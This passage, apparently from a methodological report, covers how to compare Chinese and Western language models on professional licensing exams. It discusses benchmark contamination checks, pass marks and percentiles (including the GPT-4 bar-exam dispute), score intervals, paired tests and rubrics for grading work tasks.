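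This calculation assumes that the two sets of questions are otherwise equally hard. But questions that spread online may be easier for any model that reads Chinese well, and Llama-2 is a poor control for that because it scored barely above guessing. The pattern is strong for one Chinese developer, moderate for another and absent for the developer of Baichuan2, which gained no more than Llama-2. All five models date from 2023. Online copies also do not always raise scores, since Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from exposure for any group on MMLU.

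### Test questions in named models

The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off the last 40% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known English-language test, and asked models to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The general version of Qwen2.5, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the problem, which is about perfect powers, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

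Skill at guessing how problems end cannot explain Qwen's word-for-word completions, because their rate fell to zero on 100 problems from a test released in May 2025. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar drop for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which correctly answered 60% of truncated MATH-500 problems but only 3.3% of those from AIME 2025, an American competition. Qwen2.5-Math had also memorised part of the 2024 AIME paper, while Llama could complete none of it. Here a Chinese model had memorised more of the American questions than an American model had, the opposite of what the home-country theory predicts.

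An older and less certain result concerns Chinese medical questions. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) used the fact that the order of the answer options should not matter. They compared the probabilities a language model assigns to the same question with its options in every possible order, which means 120 orders for five options. They counted a question as leaked if the published order was the most probable, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. For Qwen2-72B, 42% of the questions in CMB, a benchmark of Chinese medical examinations, counted as leaked. The Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other families, including other Chinese ones, so this is evidence about Alibaba's models more than about Chinese models in general.

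The check makes many mistakes. Ni and colleagues tested it by training Llama-2-7B once on 500 MMLU questions and holding back another 500. It flagged 62% of the trained questions, but their figures imply that it also flagged about a fifth of the held-back ones. Some of those may have been in Llama's earlier training data, or their options may have had a natural order, such as rising doses. In the same experiment with Qwen2-7B and Chinese questions, the check flagged only 26% of the trained questions. The true share for CMB could therefore be well above or below 42%, though the contrast between Qwen and other Chinese models on the same questions is hard to dismiss.

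Western models show signs of exposure too. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* found such signs for 25.2% of a set of public medical questions in Google's MedGemma-27B and 11.8% in Llama-3.3-70B. The rates for Qwen3-32B and Baichuan-M1 were substantially lower. MedGemma and Llama also lost accuracy on a subset of 200 clean questions. OpenAI's check of GPT-4, which Li and colleagues cite, flagged more than 20% of the questions in 9 of 34 examinations.

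Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, gave models the first half of medical questions and measured how closely they reproduced the second. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20 to 25%. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored far higher, and some of these open models reproduced MMLU questions almost verbatim. The divide was between open and closed models rather than Chinese and Western ones. Shao and colleagues warn that a match is strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one does not prove that the training data was free of the questions. A company may also have trained its model not to recite text.

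### What the checks can show

Searching online for copies of a question shows whether a developer could have collected it, but not whether the developer did, and it misses private question banks and books. Matching the questions against the training data is better, but *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) points out that this requires open data, which the leading developers do not provide.

The measured overlap between test questions and training data depends on what counts as a match. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite a finding that 99% of the test questions in MedQA, the American licensing benchmark, overlapped with an open training corpus by at least eight words or word pieces. A stock exam phrase such as "which of the following is the most likely" is already eight words long, so a match of that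 length can occur even if the question itself is not in the corpus.

Once a researcher has flagged questions as exposed, it makes sense to drop them for every model. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) removed each MMLU question that its check flagged for at least one model, so all the models were still compared on the same questions.

Rewording a question tests whether a model has memorised its wording. If the score falls sharply, the model may have relied on the original text, or the new version may be harder. If the score holds, the model may still remember the answer from the original. Rewording also makes copies of the question harder to find, as Cirkel and colleagues note, so it can hide prior exposure.

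An examination held after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, gives stronger protection. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compared the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's medical examination. The ministry published the 2025 questions on 28 April, after the stated cutoffs of all four models tested. However, candidates had seen the questions before publication, and the cutoff of one model, Claude Opus 4.1, was only a month before publication, so the examination date is a safer reference than the publication date. An examination held after the cutoff can also contain variants of old questions.

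The German examining authority gave Cirkel and colleagues 7,485 restricted questions from 24 examinations held between 2019 and 2024, which is unusually good material for checking prior exposure. Three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, had cutoffs between the spring and autumn papers of 2024. On the more advanced of the two examinations, their scores fell by 1.0, 3.4 and 2.8 points from spring to autumn. The scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, by 2.3 to 3.8 points, even though their cutoffs came well after both papers, so the drops probably reflect a harder autumn paper rather than exposure to the spring one.

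The result is still quite uncertain, since the interval for Google's model ran from a fall of 9.7 points to a rise of 4.0. No Chinese model had a cutoff in the right period, so the test provides no evidence about the Chinese models. The German questions had also reached licensed study platforms, and Cirkel and colleagues accept that models may have learned from those. With that caveat, the scores suggest that models can do very well without having seen the exact exam paper. On the advanced examination's text-only questions, the three leading American models scored 98 to 99% and five Chinese models scored 95 to 96%.

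### Seven models and a hundred new questions

Writing new questions seems to solve the problem of prior exposure, since no model can have memorised them. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Chinese medical licensing examination in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*. Between August and October 2024, they gave seven models all 600 questions from the 2023 exam, which they had found on public websites. Three experienced physicians then wrote 100 new questions in the same format and style.

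On the official paper, the five Chinese models scored 86.67% (Baichuan), 80.83% (ERNIE Bot), 79.33% (ChatGLM), 76.33% (Kimi) and 69.00% (Yi-large). GPT-4o scored 83.83%, and Llama 3, with 48.00%, was the only model to fail. The published scores on the new questions allow a comparison for four of the seven models.

| Model | Official questions (%) | New questions (%) | Change (points) | 95% margin of error |
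|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 86.67 | 87 | +0.3 | ±7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.83 | 84 | +0.2 | ±8 |
| Kimi | 76.33 | 85 | +8.7 | ±8 |
| Llama 3 | 48.00 | 74 | +26.0 | ±9 |

Yao and colleagues looked for consistency between the two sets as a sign that scores did not depend on prior exposure or live web search. Baichuan and GPT-4o scored almost the same on both. But with 100 questions, each question is worth one point, and these results are compatible with a true fall of 6 or 7 points for either model.

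Llama's result is a bigger problem because it scored 26 points higher on the new questions than on the official paper, which prior exposure can't explain. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that had seen the official paper should do worse on the new questions, and one that hadn't should score about the same on both. The new set must have been easier for Llama, perhaps because its Chinese was plainer or its topics were more familiar.

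The new set may have been easier for the other models too, in which case an unchanged score would hide the loss of an advantage from exposure. Llama's score rose by 1.13 in log-odds. The same rise would have taken Baichuan to about 95% and GPT-4o to about 94%, so exposure could have added 8 to 10 points to each of their scores on the official paper. Alternatively, the new set may have been easier only for Llama. Its score also rose markedly when Yao and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, which suggests that the 48% partly reflected trouble with the task itself. The data fit both explanations, so they neither establish exposure nor rule it out.

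The study's other checks are similarly weak. The researchers translated questions into English with DeepL, had a bilingual scholar review them, and gave them to GPT-4o, which scored 81%. The paper does not make clear whether they translated the official set or the new one. Either way, GPT-4o scored about 3 points lower in English than in Chinese, so poor Chinese probably did not hold it back. Translation could also have been used to check for memorised Chinese wording, but the researchers would have needed to test Baichuan for that.

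Yao and colleagues also separated out 28 questions on ethics and policy, where they expected differences between countries to matter. They report that GPT-4o came first on these with 85.71% (24 of 28), and suggest that English-trained models may allow for such differences. But Baichuan's published totals imply that it also answered 24 correctly, so the two tied. GPT-4o scored 83.7% on the other questions, a difference of less than one question out of 28.

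### Old papers and recent papers

Another check is to compare scores across exam years. Questions from older exams have had more time to spread, and Li and colleagues found that the number of copies of test questions grew quickly between 2020 and 2023. A model that relies on having seen the questions should therefore score higher on older exams.

*Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination* reports a score for each of 19 annual papers.

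| Papers | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| 2014–2022 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 2022 only | 85.3 | 85.0 |

R1's score was flat over the first ten exam papers. This could happen if the papers were equally hard and the model had seen none of them, or if it had memorised all ten. A flat score is evidence against exposure only when some papers are much less likely than others to be in the training data. A paper held after the training cutoff would be ideal, but this study has none, because DeepSeek released the base of both models in December 2024, two years after the last paper.

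The later decline is consistent with prior exposure, but it has other possible causes. The researchers point to reforms that moved the examination from memorised facts towards clinical cases. They do not discuss prior exposure among the study's limitations.

The test material may also be faulty, because the exam papers came from test-preparation firms. R1 scored 85.5% on the 2021 exam, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues had found 96% for an earlier version of R1 on that year's exam. In the first unit of the 2021 exam, both DeepSeek models got 115 of 150 questions right, their worst result in any unit of any year. Errors in the purchased questions or answer key would explain this, but so would a hard unit combined with the two models sharing the same base.

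As in the crossed design, testing a second model on the same exam papers helps to cancel out their difficulty. *Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides such data for the Chinese pharmacist examination. The researchers chose papers from 2017 to 2021 because they believed later questions were more likely to have circulated online. However, the risk is greater for the older questions, which had years longer to spread before the models were trained, and the researchers themselves collected some of them from public question banks.

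DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.2% on the 2017 paper to 88.9% on the 2021 one, while GPT-4o's stayed between 71% and 73%. DeepSeek's lead therefore shrank from about 22 points to 17, which is the direction exposure would predict but small enough to be chance. (The published overall score for GPT-4o, 76.1%, seems to contain a slip. Its results by unit add up to 1,654 correct answers, not 1,754, which makes 71.7%.)

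### New questions for both countries

A sound comparison needs new questions for each country, written to the same specification and kept private. If only the questions for China were new, Chinese models would lose any advantage they had from prior exposure, but Western models would keep their advantage on American exam papers.

The specification should fix whatever could make one set easier than the other: the proportions of each subject and of local and universal questions, the number of options, the length of the cases and the intended difficulty. Professionals in each country then write questions from current textbooks, laws and guidelines. They should not adapt past exam papers, which would only produce close variants of existing questions, or use a language model, because the questions might favour that model. Models may have been trained on the same textbooks, and the design deliberately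 allows that advantage.

A hundred questions per country are too few to compare two models precisely. On about 18% of the official questions, either Baichuan or GPT-4o was right and the other was wrong. At that rate, 100 questions measure one model's lead over another to within about 8 percentage points, and 800 measure it to within 3.

The researcher should also run the same models on recent public papers. On each country's examination,

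exposure advantage = home group's lead on the public paper − its lead on the new questions.

Suppose the Chinese models lead by 8 points on the public Chinese paper and by 5 on the new questions, while the Western models lead by 4 on the public American paper and by 3 on the new ones. The exposure advantage is then 3 points on the Chinese paper and 1 on the American, and the average home advantage falls from 6 points to 4. This method works only if the new questions are no easier for one group than for the other, as Llama's result shows. Trying the new questions on human candidates first would show whether they are too easy in general, and including several models from each side would help to show whether they are easier for a particular model.

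Keeping the questions private is hard because testing a closed model means sending every question to the company that built it. The contract should forbid the company from storing the questions or training on them, and the researcher should still replace a good part of the set before each new round. To let outsiders find mistakes, the researcher should also publish the specification and a few sample questions at the start, and release each question with its answer once it is no longer used in the test.

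## Pass marks and what to report instead

After writing new questions and choosing a matched set of models, a researcher still has to decide how to report the results. Many studies report only which models passed. Examination authorities set the pass mark, the score a human candidate needs to earn the qualification, in several ways.

### How authorities set a pass mark

The simplest way to set a pass mark is to require a fixed share of the points. China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security applies a 60% rule to many qualifications. Social workers need 60 of the 100 points on each paper, according to a 2022 ministry notice that Qi and colleagues cite. Doctors need 360 of 600. Zong and colleagues used 60% as the common standard for all 14 studies in their review. But a fixed share doesn't adjust for difficulty. If one year's paper is unusually hard, fewer candidates pass, even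 if they know as much as the previous year's.

Other authorities ask a panel of experts how well a candidate who only just deserves the licence would do. In the Angoff method, each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly, and the pass mark is the sum of the panel's average estimates. Suppose an exam has 100 one-point questions, and the averages are 0.9 for each of 30 easy questions, 0.6 for each of 50 ordinary ones and 0.4 for each of 20 hard ones. The pass mark is then 27 + 30 + 8, or 65 points. A harder exam would have a lower pass mark, provided the panel judges the difficulty correctly.

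Some examinations are competitive. Korea's bar examination passes only a certain proportion of candidates, those with the highest scores, which usually puts the cut-off at about 54% of the points. Other examinations require both an overall mark and a minimum in each subject. On the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2024 bar examination, candidates needed 93 of 175 points (53%) and at least 40% in each of constitutional, civil and criminal law, according to *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026).

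The same examination can have different pass marks even within one country. Many American states share the Uniform Bar Examination, which is scored out of 400. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives the pass mark as 266 in New York and Illinois and 270 in most of the other states that use it. Arizona required 273 when ABA Journal published *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. A candidate with 268 points could therefore qualify in New York but not in Arizona. The scores are scaled using a conversion chart, so 270 points does not mean 67.5% of the questions were answered correctly.

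A model that passes in both China and the United States has met two different standards. If it passes in China and fails in the United States, it may know Chinese practice better, or the American standard may be higher. The crossed design can separate these explanations only if the researcher reports the scores. The scores in the invented example that introduced the design were 88, 86, 80 and 90. All four would pass under a 60% rule, so a report that gave only pass or fail results would not show the home advantage of 6 points.

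### Why researchers use them

Pass marks have several advantages. They are public, and the authority usually sets the rule before anyone tests a model, so the researcher can't choose a threshold that suits the results. They are also used to decide who receives the qualification. And they are easy to understand. The manager of a social service agency may not know whether 77 points on law and policy is good, but will know what it means to pass.

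A clear failure is useful information too. If a model scores 40% on an examination that new practitioners must pass, the agency has good reason not to rely on the model.

### Large gaps and half-point failures

On the law paper of the social work examination, ERNIE scored 84 and Mistral 62, and both passed. On applied knowledge, DeepSeek scored 59.5 and failed by half a point. The examination gives half a point for a correct option on a partly answered select-all-that-apply question, so one more correct option could have changed the result.

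We can estimate how much luck affects a score by treating the 80 questions on a paper as a sample of all those the examiners could have set. A model's true score is its average over all such papers. For example, a model with a true score of 65 might earn, on average, 41 of the 60 points on single-answer questions and 24 of the 40 on select-all-that-apply questions. On the latter, which are worth two points each, it might get full marks 45% of the time, one point 30% of the time and nothing 25% of the time. If its results on different questions are independent, the variance of its total score is the sum of the variances of its scores on each question.

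| Question type | Number | Average points per question | Variance per question | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 60 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 13.0 |
| Two points | 20 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 13.2 |
| Whole paper | 80 | – | – | 26.2 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 26.2, or about 5 points, so a model with a true score of 65 falls below 60 about one time in six. A model with a true score of 55 passes about one time in six. If the first model must pass both papers and has a true score of 65 on each, it fails at least one about 30% of the time. The 20 two-point questions cause half of this uncertainty, although they carry only 40% of the points.

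Setting the temperature to zero, as Qi and colleagues did, does not remove this error, because the error comes from the choice of questions.

By the same method, the standard deviation is about 4 points for ERNIE's score of 84 and about 5 for Mistral's 62, so luck is very unlikely to explain the 22-point difference. DeepSeek missed the pass mark by a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be luck. Reporting only passes and failures leaves out the well-supported difference between ERNIE and Mistral but includes DeepSeek's narrow miss.

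Something similar happened with the German medical licensing examination, which also has a 60% pass mark. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-3.5 answered 58% of the questions correctly over three sittings. It passed the April 2022 sitting with 61% and failed the other two, while the students' average stayed at about 76%. A researcher who had used only the April exam would have reported that GPT-3.5 could pass.

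Reporting how far a model scored from the pass mark, as well as whether it passed, is helpful. *Evaluating the competency of ChatGPT in MRCP Part 1* does this for British postgraduate medical examinations. GPT-3.5 failed eight of nine examinations, but its average score was only 5 points below the pass mark. GPT-4 passed nine of eleven and averaged 13.6 points above the pass mark.

### When every model passes

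Pass rates could still separate models a few years ago. Zong and colleagues compared 27 published results for GPT-3.5 on Chinese medical examinations with 13 for GPT-4 and found GPT-4 passed significantly more often. They call the comparison exploratory because the studies used different questions and methods. Several results also came from the same study, so they were not independent.

Pass marks can't distinguish between models that all pass. For instance, the three leading American models and the five Chinese models that took the advanced German medical examination would all pass it, although the Chinese models made at least twice as many mistakes.

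### Questions that are hard for people

Using a pass mark for a model also means assuming that what is hard for people is hard for models. An Angoff panel estimates how a weak human candidate would do, and its estimates may be useless for a language model. Huang and colleagues found that the best model scored 87.3% on the 616 traditional Chinese medicine questions that all three practitioners got wrong, almost the same as its 86.7% on the whole set.

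Results on the bar examination are more mixed. Civil procedure was the hardest of seven subjects for both GPT-4 (61.1%) and the average American student (59%). But GPT-4 scored only 64.9% on torts, the law of civil wrongs, making it one of the model's worst subjects, while students averaged 71%, one of their best results. On the evidence questions, GPT-4 scored 20 percentage points higher than the students.

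An examiner can usually assume that a person who passes with 65% knows the basics and lost marks mostly on the harder questions. But a model with 65% may have answered some of the hardest questions correctly and missed several that any new practitioner would know.

### Fourteen Korean licences

*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to judge models by official pass rules. Its benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, from July 2025, has 2,822 questions from the latest examinations for 14 Korean professional licences in law, tax and accounting, valuation, and medicine. For most of these, the researchers downloaded the government's files, had GPT-4o convert them to text, and had people check the result.

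To pass all but two of the licensing examinations, a model needed an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject. The examination for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, required only the 40% minimum in each subject. For the lawyers' examination, the researchers used the usual cut-off of 54.2%.

| Model | Developer | Average score (%) | Licences passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
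| o1 | OpenAI | 78.1 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Anthropic | 77.7 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | Anthropic | 74.5 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 73.0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 71.3 | 7 |
| Grok-3-beta | xAI | 68.4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Alibaba | 68.2 | 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Meta | 68.1 | 4 |

The model o1 had the highest average, but Claude passed two more licences with a slightly lower one. Three lower-scoring models with averages within 0.3 points of each other passed seven, six and four licences. Hong and colleagues conclude that balanced competence across subjects matters, which is reasonable because an average lets a strong subject make up for a very weak one.

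The difference between twelve licences and ten is fragile, though. One of the two extra licences came from the lawyers' examination, where Claude answered 84 of 150 questions correctly and needed 82, while o1 answered 74 correctly. With so few questions, Claude's score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and it passed by less than 2. The cut-off also comes from the full bar examination, which includes essays, but the models answered only multiple-choice questions.

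The subject minimums did reveal gaps in local knowledge. Qwen3-235B, Llama-4-Maverick and o3-mini each scored more than 85% on the pharmacists' examination but failed because they missed the minimum in law. No model passed the examinations for judicial scriveners or public accountants. Claude scored 78.9% on the accountants' paper, so it presumably missed the minimum in a single subject.

Hong and colleagues also compared KMMLU-Pro with a Korean translation of MMLU. Four models scored about the same on both benchmarks in medicine, but their scores differed much more in law, probably because the translated questions still test American law. Some of the gap may also arise because Korean licensing exams in law are harder than MMLU's law questions, regardless of which country's law is tested.

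The Korean exams are also useful for comparing Western and Chinese models because they come from a third country. DeepSeek-R1, the best Chinese model in the test, trailed o1 by 6.8 points on average. It was only 1 point behind on the pharmacists' exam and 4 on the physicians', but 11 on the lawyers' and 13 on the appraisers'. Counting licences gives a score of ten to seven, which doesn't show how close the models were in medicine or how far apart they were in valuation.

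The language of the instructions mattered for a few models. The questions were always in Korean, but the researchers tested some models with Korean instructions and with English ones, and reported whichever version had the better overall average. Most of these models' scores changed little. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 71.3% with English instructions and 70.6% with Korean ones. But Llama-4-Maverick fell from 68.1% with English instructions to 57.2% with Korean ones, and the smaller Llama-4-Scout fell from 58.1% to 28.7%. Both Llama models ended their answers with an English phrase instead of the requested Korean format, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of their answers. Under a pass rule, a formatting problem like this could be mistaken for a lack of professional competence.

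When Claude and a Qwen model reasoned for longer, their overall scores rose, but they barely improved on the examinations for judicial scriveners and herb pharmacists. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 69.2% on the customs brokers' examination, compared with 47.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. On the lawyers' examination, R1 scored 38% and V3 scored 36%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model calculate and apply rules but cannot supply a Korean statute it never learned.

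A model's pass count can fall while its average score rises. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 7 points higher on average but passed two licences instead of three.

Passing in KMMLU-Pro means reaching the required marks on the multiple-choice questions that Hong and colleagues kept. They left out the essays, the questions with pictures that they could not describe in words, and the questions with more than one accepted answer. So no model in this study met all the requirements for a Korean licence that includes an essay stage.

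### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

A percentile gives the share of human candidates a model outscored, which seems to solve some of these problems. But a 2023 dispute shows how much that figure depends on which candidates the researcher counts.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Katz and colleagues had run the test. Half of the points came from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer practical tasks. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored about 297 out of 400 overall, well above every state's pass mark.

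The percentile appeared only in a footnote to the draft of their paper. The organisation that writes the examination does not publish score distributions, so the researchers used a chart from Illinois for the February 2019 examination. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) objected that most people who sit the examination in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. He recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

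| Comparison group | Whole examination (percentile) | Multiple choice (percentile) | Written work (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, took the average for first-time candidates from official figures, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but his tables put it at the 45th, which a quick check supports. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and fail, and 62 score below GPT-4. So 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%, score below GPT-4.

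Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with pre-pandemic candidates; the pandemic may have set back later students. Both points could justify a somewhat higher percentile, but neither addresses the objection that February candidates are mostly people who have failed before.

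The two sides mostly disagreed about the comparison group. GPT-4 probably did outscore about nine in ten February candidates. But many readers took the figure to mean that it knew more law than nine in ten lawyers. That claim requires comparing GPT-4 with the people who passed, and it scored slightly below the middle of that group.

Martínez also questioned the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6%. The essay scores are less certain because the graders, though lawyers, had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew they were marking a machine's work. GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples, which moved it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time candidates.

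A comparison between countries would have these difficulties with both examinations. If a Chinese model reached the 80th percentile in China and the 70th in the United States, the difference could come entirely from who takes each examination.

### Scores, intervals and paired tests

A study should report the score for each section and each type of question, instead of a pass-or-fail result or a percentile. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek* (Hong, Huang and Gao, 2026) gave the two models 100 questions from the bank for China's senior qualification in ultrasound medicine. ChatGPT-5 got 74 right and DeepSeek got 60, so both would pass if the pass mark were 60%.

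The breakdown by question type is more informative. On the 60 questions with ultrasound images, ChatGPT-5 led 61.7% to 40%. On the 40 text questions, it led 92.5% to 90%, a difference of one question. Someone who wants help with written material has little reason to prefer either model. The overall gap of 14 points also depends on the share of image questions, which the researchers did not match to the real examination. If that share were 20% instead of 60%, the same accuracies would give a gap of about 6 points.

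Each score needs an interval. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

DeepSeek scored 60%, plus or minus 10 points, and ChatGPT-5 scored 74%, plus or minus 9. For a section with only 20 questions, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. The ultrasound study had 20 questions for each of five specialties, which helps explain why it found no significant difference between the models within any specialty.

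The two overall intervals overlap, but one model may still be better than the other. Both answered the same questions, so a hard selection would have lowered both scores. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 right | 55 | 19 |
| ChatGPT-5 wrong | 5 | 21 |

The models differed on 24 questions. If they were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.007. The researchers reported p = 0.035 because they used an unpaired test, which is meant for two separate sets of questions. The paired interval for the 14-point gap is also narrower, at about 5 to 23 points instead of 1 to 27. The conclusion stays the same here, but with a smaller gap the unpaired test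 could easily miss a real difference.

McNemar's test applies to answers marked either right or wrong. For questions with partial credit, the researcher can calculate the difference in points on each question and repeatedly resample the questions to see how much the average difference varies. A study with four models on each side has 16 Chinese–Western pairs, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 equally good pairs will look different by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. Even with these calculations, drawing a conclusion about two countries requires testing more than two models.

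### Partial credit, skipped questions and confidence

The rule for partial credit can change the ranking. On the traditional Chinese medicine test's questions with several correct answers, the small model Qwen3.5-2B chose exactly the right set 4.9% of the time, compared with 18.1% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. But Qwen chose fewer than two options on average, where the key had 3.5, and 81% of its choices were correct. Gemma chose 3.8 options on average, and 76% were correct. The social work examination's partial-credit rule, which gives nothing if any chosen option is wrong, would favour Qwen's shorter answers and might put it ahead.

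Japan's bar examination has a different rule for some groups of three or more questions. A candidate loses two points for one mistake and all the points for the group for two or more. Suppose a candidate makes two mistakes in total across two groups worth 3 points each. The candidate keeps 3 points if both mistakes are in the same group, but only 2 if there is one in each. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore get different official scores. A study should state the rule and report both plain accuracy and the official score.

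The researcher should report how many questions each model skipped, its score with and without those questions, and how it does on them when it has to answer. If a model then gets most of them right, it was skipping too many questions.

Confidence ratings can separate models with similar scores. Huang and colleagues measured the margin, on a logarithmic scale, between the probabilities each model gave its first- and second-choice letters. The difference between the average margins for right and wrong answers was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, although the two models were about equally accurate. The useful range of margins varied almost tenfold between model families, so the raw numbers are hard to compare. A more robust approach is to rank each model's answers by confidence and report the accuracy of the most confident half, which shows users how far to trust a model when its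 confidence is high.

### Serious mistakes and the reasons behind answers

Most examinations penalize all wrong answers equally. A model that gets the year of a regulation wrong loses as many marks as one that recommends ten times the safe dose. Before testing begins, professionals can rate every wrong option as harmless, in need of correction or dangerous. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 questions, one of them dangerous, and another makes seven, four of them dangerous. A hospital should probably choose the first model, even though the second has the better score.

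Dangerous mistakes are rare, so the counts will be small. A model that makes none in 160 questions could still have a true rate of almost 2%. The ratings may also depend on the country, since a dose that is dangerous under one country's guideline may be normal under another's. Raters from both countries should therefore agree on the categories, or the researcher should report their ratings separately.

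The criticism of GPT-4's essay marks suggests that experts reviewing the reasons behind a model's answers should use a written marking guide, practise on trial answers, and not know which model wrote each answer. Reports should break the results down by section, because an overall figure would have hidden a difference in the social work study. A median of 42.1% of the Chinese models' wrong answers on law had valid reasoning, compared with 33.2% for the Western models. On applied knowledge, the figures were 31.5% and 32.8%.

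In the ultrasound study, for example, both models were wrong on 21 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on all 21. If they had picked independently and at random among the four wrong options, they would have agreed on about five. The models may have learned the same mistakes, or some official answers may be out of date. The answers to these questions need review, and an expert could check all 21 in an afternoon.

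### Human candidates for comparison

A human score helps readers judge whether a model's score of 75% is good, but it has to come from enough people. The radiation oncology study tested only one doctor. If practitioners' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, one person's score estimates the average only to within about 20 points. With 25 people the margin is about 4 points, and with 100 it is about 2.

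How researchers combine the human answers also affects the comparison. The practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine were right about 62% of the time individually, but a majority vote of three was right 64.9% of the time. A hospital that would otherwise ask one practitioner should compare the model with the individual figure.

Each examination in a comparison between China and the West needs its own human sample. First-time candidates are a sensible choice on both sides, because repeat candidates distorted the bar examination result. They should answer exactly the same questions as the models, under examination conditions, including any questions the researcher later drops. The researcher should publish the full distribution of the candidates' scores and say which of them have since qualified, so that readers can compare a model with all candidates or only with those who passed.

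## From examinations to work tasks

Multiple-choice examinations do not test whether a model can produce the work that employers pay for, such as a financial analysis or a legal memo. Evaluators have therefore begun to ask models for finished work. The model usually acts as an agent, meaning it opens files, uses tools such as a spreadsheet or a search engine, and submits a result after many steps.

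Many older tests have also become too easy. *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, an October 2026 column in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, cites a count of 295 benchmarks scored out of 100. The best model scored above 90 on 105 of them. That autumn the American company Surge AI released new sets of work tasks in programming, spreadsheets, medicine and finance, and the best models completed only 24% to 42% of them.

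Realistic tasks need evidence of validity, just as examinations do. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) warn in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that tests of knowledge work largely follow the logic of older language tests, so a higher score does not reliably mean that a system would do the work better.

### How evaluators grade finished work

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a work task such as writing a memo can have more than one good answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer must meet. *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a finance task about the American health insurer Centene. The model has to read two years of company filings, calculate what share of premiums went to medical care, and judge whether Centene owes its customers a rebate.

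A hypothetical rubric for this task gives two points for using the right filings, three for the correct shares, three for the legal threshold and two for the conclusion. A model that gets the threshold wrong, and therefore the conclusion, earns five of the ten points, or none if the evaluator gives credit only for a complete answer.

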